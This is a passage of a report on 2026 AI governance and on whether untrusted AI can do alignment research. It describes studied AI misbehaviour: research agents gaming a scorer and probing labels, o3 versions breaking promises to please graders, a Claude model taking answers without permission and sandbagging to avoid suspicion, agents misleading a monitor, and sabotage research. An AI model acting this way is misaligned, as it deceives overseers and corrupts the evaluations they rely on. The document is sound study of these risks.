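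| Admitting embedded evaluators | Exposure of secrets and embarrassing findings | The evaluators' published conclusions |

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, the outsiders Amodei promised employee-like access in September. The White House Accord has since encouraged other companies to take similar steps. METR staff had already been given such access. From 12 August to 29 October, they worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

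In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR's evaluators found that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

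The arrangement still let Anthropic control what the public could read. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said these details could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and a reader cannot tell which reason mattered more. METR could at least say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. Unless a law requires outside evaluation, a company can also end it.

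### Whether the restraint matches the acceleration

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated the new rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

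METR guessed that AI's own help accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

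A six-week delay is small compared with this speed-up. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then resumed at twice its old speed, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Even if the true speed-up were only 1.3 times, they would bring about 60 weeks' worth. The real delay is smaller still, because work on existing models continues while pretraining is on hold. Anthropic would have to do much more to return to the pace of 2025, which many people already considered too fast.

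The companies also have more to lose by slowing down. Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November followed a share sale that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not panic. They may value caution, or they may have thought the delay too short to matter. A year-long delay would test which explanation is right. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing because it still had a lot of safety work to do, according to Luo. For now, it would not have to explain a pause to public shareholders.

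A company's lead over its rivals puts a harder limit on what it can achieve alone. If American companies are only a few months apart, one that holds back for longer than that will no longer have the most capable model, and its restraint will no longer determine what gets built first. Companies have been willing to delay for weeks, usually after something has gone wrong. To delay for a year without losing the lead, a company would need its rivals to wait too.

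## How far governments and courts have restrained AI companies

A government can make every company in its territory wait, which no company can do to its rivals. In the United States, no law in December 2026 requires a company to get permission before it trains a powerful model or uses one internally. But the federal government has forced one company to withdraw its best models, using a power that Congress created for other purposes. These are the main public controls on American companies:

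| Control | Who must comply | Stage | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Mainly release, plus reports of incidents | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Oversight inside the company | No penalty |
| Federal security review | Developers that volunteer | Up to 30 days before public release | No penalty |
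| Export-control directive | The company that receives it | Foreign nationals' access to finished models | Civil or criminal penalties |

### What the state laws require

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It will apply these duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time will make Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

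Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions and the state checks whether they follow them. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which rules would work. They also call the law a first step and expect California to need a further response to recursive self-improvement. Some of the evidence would bear directly on alignment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that safety incidents under the state laws include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

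The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fines.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, which would have banned the release or use of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

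### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord is not specifically about superintelligence. It is a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The vice president praised it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

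The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to these, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

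The auditors have no fixed deadline. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. An auditor who found a dangerous model could tell the board but could not stop its release.

The auditors may also lack good tests. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's own proposal for a federal framework relies on audits and evaluations whose methods do not exist yet. The accord could still lead to something stronger, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force.

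### When Washington blocked a model

In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up the voluntary security review. On 12 June the Commerce Department acted without a company's consent when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had unveiled only days earlier. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the ban as the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

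Officials feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software, but Anthropic considered the problem narrow. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5, and four days later Anthropic announced that Fable 5 could return worldwide. Meanwhile, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said this should not become the normal way to release a model (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

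The interventions continued after the June bans ended. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Reuters reported that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American systems were secure (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

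This is the best evidence so far that a government can stop a release. The government acted within days of the launch and needed no new law, and the company obeyed. The restrictions covered access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Officials were worried about hackers and foreign users, so the case is weak evidence of what they would do if a company were secretly training an AI with dangerous goals of its own.

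The decision was also open to doubt. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those already posed by publicly available models, including Chinese ones. The more powerful Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the military use of AI. Representative Lori Trahan complained of "No law. No process. No oversight." A company can't design a model to meet a standard it doesn't know, and officials with this much discretion can favour one company over another.

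Other governments have some control over releases too. The AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market or withdraw it, and China requires many public chatbots to register before launch. Neither power would stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

### What Congress could add

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

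| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over release | Government could block dangerous models | Companies would need approval for every release of an advanced model | Government could block dangerous models |
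| Power to limit capability growth | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would substantially regulate a company's own research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The regulator could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which could include compute. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office.

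Even so, the act would allow but not require officials to limit capability growth. They would also have to measure abilities that METR has found increasingly hard to measure. A weaker bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would help with this. It would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

Maloy is the only Republican among the main sponsors, and none of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

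The proposals have become stricter. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that July's version of the FRONTIER Act let developers decide whether to release dangerous models. The bill would also have overridden some state laws immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would have taken years to set up. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

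AI companies are trying to influence how far they are restrained. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release.

### Responsibility after the fact

Courts can make a company pay for harm it has caused, and the prospect of paying may make it more careful. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

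Courts usually hold a company responsible only for harm it should have foreseen. OpenAI could argue that nobody told its agents to attack anyone, while California could reply that people have warned about this kind of behaviour for years. The SAFE AI Act would make such cases easier to win by holding developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Liability deters small harms better than catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion, a twentieth of the total. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but no insurer could cover human extinction, and no one would survive to bring a claim.

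A second lawsuit seeks to prevent the harm by blocking further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

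If the nonprofits won, a judge could order the companies to stop training, a power the state laws do not give regulators. But the case looks difficult. Private parties can use this law only if they have lost money or property because of an unfair practice, although California's Supreme Court has accepted that an organisation's spending to counter a practice can count as such a loss. A judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced to build, with far less technical help than a regulator would have. And the order would bind only the companies sued, so other developers could continue training, as with any one-sided halt.

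### Why antitrust law may hinder a slowdown

AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law may prevent them. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to withhold better models for six months, their customers could argue that the agreement deprived them of products that competition would have provided.

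A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, reasoning that Congress had chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception for dangerous kinds of competition.

No court has ruled on whether antitrust law allows AI companies to agree to a safety pause, and a judge might treat a narrow agreement about testing more leniently than a general slowdown. The uncertainty could still deter companies. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers or state governments could, and private parties who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses.

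Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies to slow development. Each company can still legally slow down on its own, and companies can jointly ask the government to impose limits, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying. If Congress wanted a slowdown, it could make the obstacle much smaller by exempting safety agreements. A bipartisan bill introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour and would probably not cover an agreement on how fast to improve models.

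### What governments have promised each other

An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue developing advanced AI, and the two governments have only begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

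The channel could be useful in an emergency. If runaway American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, the US could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack, though China might not believe it. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a shared need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

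Human control over military decisions would limit how the countries use AI, but they could still build more powerful systems. Without a shared text, neither country can point to a term that the other has broken. The talks may still help if each government is trying to find out whether the other would prefer restraint, and two rivals may be able to manage only a vague promise at first.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks,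 and beneficial uses of AI.

The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would probably be a set of principles. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Independent checks would also require access to the models. The White House's request about British testers shows that Washington can easily delay that access, even for a close ally.

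### Whether governments can catch up

In June, officials were worried about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then a new model. By the end of November, OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, and Congress had not passed any of its main frontier AI bills.

Laws can be slow to take effect even after lawmakers pass them. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the audits start about 18 months later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect 18 months after it became law, though the regulator could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the regulator could start limiting capability growth in July 2028. At the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of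 2028, a few months after the limits could start.

Some people expect a crisis to make governments move much faster, and the events of 2026 partly support this view. Within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, adds that the government could also order a shutdown. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, attributed their push to the growing alarm.

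Alarm has also changed what politicians will say. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff admitted it was fair to ask whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened enough. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

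Alarm about AI has so far produced many more bills than laws. Senators told Stanciuc (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026) that none of the September proposals was moving, including one from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. Perhaps no incident in 2026 was bad enough to change that. The July text of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the Hugging Face break-in fell far below those thresholds.

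Relying on a worse incident is risky because it might come too late or be too large to recover from. Fear can also lead a government to respond badly. After Anthropic warned officials about Mythos, the officials restricted foreigners' access but let American development continue, and a more frightened government might race harder. The December bills would at least give Congress a safety law to start from.

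## Whether AI that is not yet trusted can do alignment research

Companies have so far held back for weeks, and no government has made them wait much longer. If the available time stays short, AI will have to do a lot of alignment research quickly, before anyone can be sure it is honest. In experiments in 2026, AI did some of this research better and more cheaply than people. But the experiments used problems where people could easily measure success, which they can't do in much alignment research.

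### Which results people can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as whether a program runs. A fuzzy task lacks one, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement tends to be wrong in the same direction.

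Alignment research includes all of these:

| Task | How people can check the result |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about a training method | Run a proof checker |
| Make a model lie less on a benchmark | Run the benchmark |
| Find a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model | Compare the answer with the goal they chose |
| Decide whether a benchmark really measures honesty | Ask experts, who may disagree |
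| Combine a hundred studies into one estimate of a model's safety | No reliable way before the model's release |
| Predict whether a method will work on a much more capable model | Build that model and see, which may be too late |

People can get a lot of mathematics from AI they don't trust. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to rely on the agents' honesty. Alignment researchers could use proofs in the same way, but nobody yet knows how to write "this AI will do what we intend" as a theorem.

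Capability research has more crisp tasks than alignment research. A company can train a model, test it, change something and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they study weaker models or artificial situations and have to judge how much they can learn from the results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that scientists have often made such judgments badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers might not discover a mistake until it causes a disaster.

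### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The best-known experiment in automated alignment research is Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026). It gave a team of AI agents a small version of a central problem in alignment, which is how people could supervise an AI smarter than they are. A weak model stood in for the humans and labelled examples, with some mistakes. The agents had to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels so that it performed better than the weak one.

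The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent if it learned from perfect labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75 percent recovers three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

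This comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans were adjusting old methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring system as often as they liked, and some abused this. They trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. For a few difficult examples, they submitted both possible answers and used the change in score to find the correct label. In the coding version of the task, they ran the programs they were meant to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them.

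The agents developed their ideas on the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues then tried two of these ideas on mathematics and coding. One worked on both and the other only on mathematics. They also tried one of the better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, but the score improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they applied the idea badly. They may be right, but a method that works only on small models would be little help with a superintelligence.

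### Fixing ten known faults

A second Anthropic study had stronger safeguards against cheating and a wider range of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to reduce it by retraining a small open-weight model. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate AI monitor read their code before each run, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

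The agents' top method for each fault also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the faults but did not remove them. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' price advantage is clearer. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could run nearly forty agents for the price of one researcher.

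The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own. But people had chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and this choice mattered a great deal because methods the agents developed against only one benchmark did not work well elsewhere.

One experiment tested something close to the plan that Leike and Carlsmith describe, in which one AI helps to align a slightly better one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training.

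This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was improving the model's score on the same kind of automated audit that later measured its success. The audit covered only the ten known faults, so a fault that nobody had thought to measure would not have affected the score. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning.

### Choosing problems and interpreting results

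Researchers also have to decide what to study and what their results mean. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. To test smaller choices, the company took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared Claude's choice with the person's. It preferred the choice made by the best model of November 2025 51 percent of the time, and the choice made by the best model of April 2026 64 percent of the time.

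The test suggests that the models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic made in September. Anthropic's own post on the pace of AI development puts the February figure at under 1 percent. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The estimate also covers AI research in general, so it doesn't show how much alignment research Claude leads.

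In October, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 of its own work tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

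An alignment researcher who made that mistake could conclude that a model was unable to do something dangerous when the experiment had only stopped it from trying. A careful reviewer would catch this in a single report but might miss it among a thousand.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but that no model met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan in which AI systems judge one another's research. Epoch's work is not alignment research, and the rise from 65 to 82 percent in a month suggests that these weaknesses may not last. However,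 they affect the parts of research that people find hardest to check.

Until the models get better at these parts, AI will shorten alignment research less than the headline scores suggest. Suppose the research would take humans ten years, half of it on checkable tasks. If AI did that half ten times faster, the whole would still take five and a half years, and it would take five even if AI did that half instantly. Capability research would speed up more if a larger share of it were checkable. Chen and colleagues add that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and research on those would be much slower.

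### Work that is plausible but wrong

An AI that isn't hostile can still produce misleading research. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, and still expect serious mistakes that nobody notices. Companies train models on human approval, so when people can't tell good research from bad, the training removes only the mistakes they notice.

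AI can also make mistakes that few human researchers would make, so few reviewers would think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a secret test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people start out thinking that a new model is as likely to be scheming as not. They then read ten studies with reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if they all depend on the same assumption, so that their results would all be reassuring or all be worrying, they provide no more evidence than one study, and the chance is still about 33 percent. Human researchers share assumptions too, but a thousand copies of one model have the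 same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

### Work shaped to please the grader

A model might also learn to prioritize its score over the task. This is normally hard to detect, because a model trying to get a good grade and one trying to do what its developers intend will both behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell them apart.

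They took a version of OpenAI's o3 model and made two copies. They trained one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. For the other copy they swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. If the model ignored the grader, the two copies should break the promise about equally often, or the second copy should do so more. They repeated this with versions from early and late in o3's training:

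| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version was far more willing to do what it believed the grader wanted. The versions came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages may not apply to released models. The trend also varied between tasks. But companies are using more and more reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues expect that to make the problem worse.

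An AI whose goal was to get good reviews for its alignment research would do excellent work on questions where reviewers could judge the quality, and write whatever seemed most convincing on questions they couldn't check. More training might not help, because the AI could learn what reviewers look for without learning to aim for the truth.

Such a model could also do well on a test of whether it was trying to please graders. In one transcript from the study, a model decided to side with users because it expected the graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

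### Deliberate sabotage

A scheming AI could go further and sabotage the research, for example by hiding a flaw in a method meant to control its successor. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic instructed models to spoil machine-learning experiments without being caught. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded only under some conditions. That model is now old, and a newer one would presumably be better at sabotage, though newer monitors would also be better at detecting it.

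Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 of their agents' attempts and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals, for instance by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from a cheating attempt that the monitor caught. However, the agents were not trying very hard to escape notice, and the count leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed.

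Sabotage is much less dangerous when an AI's work can be checked. A hostile AI can refuse to find a proof, but it can't get a false one past a sound proof checker. It could do far more damage by falsely telling a company that its next model is safe.

### Wentworth's objection

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that people worry too much about sabotage and too little about honest failure. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that disaster is most likely to come from "slop", work that looks good and is wrong. In this scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, gets a plausible but wrong answer, finds no fault in it and builds the superintelligence. The plan fails because neither the AI nor the people checking its work were good enough at the problem, even though the AI wasn't plotting anything.

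Wentworth argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that customers who don't understand a problem will struggle to hire someone to solve it, because they can't explain exactly what they need or recognise a bad solution. In his view, using an AI instead of a person doesn't remove this difficulty.

Kokotajlo wants years of research rather than months for a related reason. People need time to find hidden failures, and a company with a few months would probably fix the faults it could see and have to hope there were no others.

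Leike replies that judging research is often easier than inventing it. Wen and colleagues, who include Leike, offer some support for this. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. But these ideas came with a score, which Wentworth's company would not have.

They also reply, more ambitiously, that if researchers found a general way for a weak teacher to train a strong student on problems where the results can be checked, people could use it to train AI for tasks that they can't judge well themselves. The failure to improve Sonnet 4 suggests that researchers have not found such a method yet.

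Carlsmith would also begin with checkable research and use it to improve people's judgement. One approach is to split a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help but doubt that existing versions are enough, because some of the smaller questions will still be matters of opinion, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice. Another approach is to train AI on questions with known answers and hope that it does equally well on the rest, but people would need some way to judge its other answers to find out whether it does.

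Wentworth's objection is consistent with the evidence so far, since no experiment has given AI the part of the problem that worries him. But as Leike has argued, the objection applies to human researchers too. It is therefore a reason to go slowly whoever does the research, and a reason to prefer humans only if AI's mistakes are harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that they are, which seems likely for models trained to win approval.

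### What would show that delegation works

Higher scores on known faults would add little. A better test would use questions that the AI's supervisors cannot check but that someone else can answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise AI on problems that experts can judge, or giving an AI the early notes from a finished project whose results it has never seen. If the supervisors accepted the right conclusions and rejected the wrong ones, that would be evidence that people can oversee research they could not have done themselves.

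The supervisors should also be tested against an adversary. One team could instruct an AI to hide errors in a large collection of research, and another could use AI to look for them. To pass, the second team would have to find nearly all the serious errors, including those planted by an AI more capable than its own. If it found only the poorly hidden ones, nobody could safely rely on similar research from an AI that might be scheming.

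The most direct test would follow real models from one generation to the next. Before a company trained a new model, its AI researchers would record their predictions of which alignment methods would still work on it and which new faults would appear. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to predict the new faults. If the AI researchers gave each of a hundred methods a 90 percent chance of working, about ninety should work, even after long reinforcement learning and on tests that the AI researchers had not seen.

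Accurate predictions across several generations of models would be much better evidence than anything available in December 2026, but they would take time to collect. If a company trained a new generation every six months, four generations would take two years, and each would be more dangerous than the last. People would still have to decide whether that record applied to the first model capable of taking over.

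## When to build: what each position implies for timing

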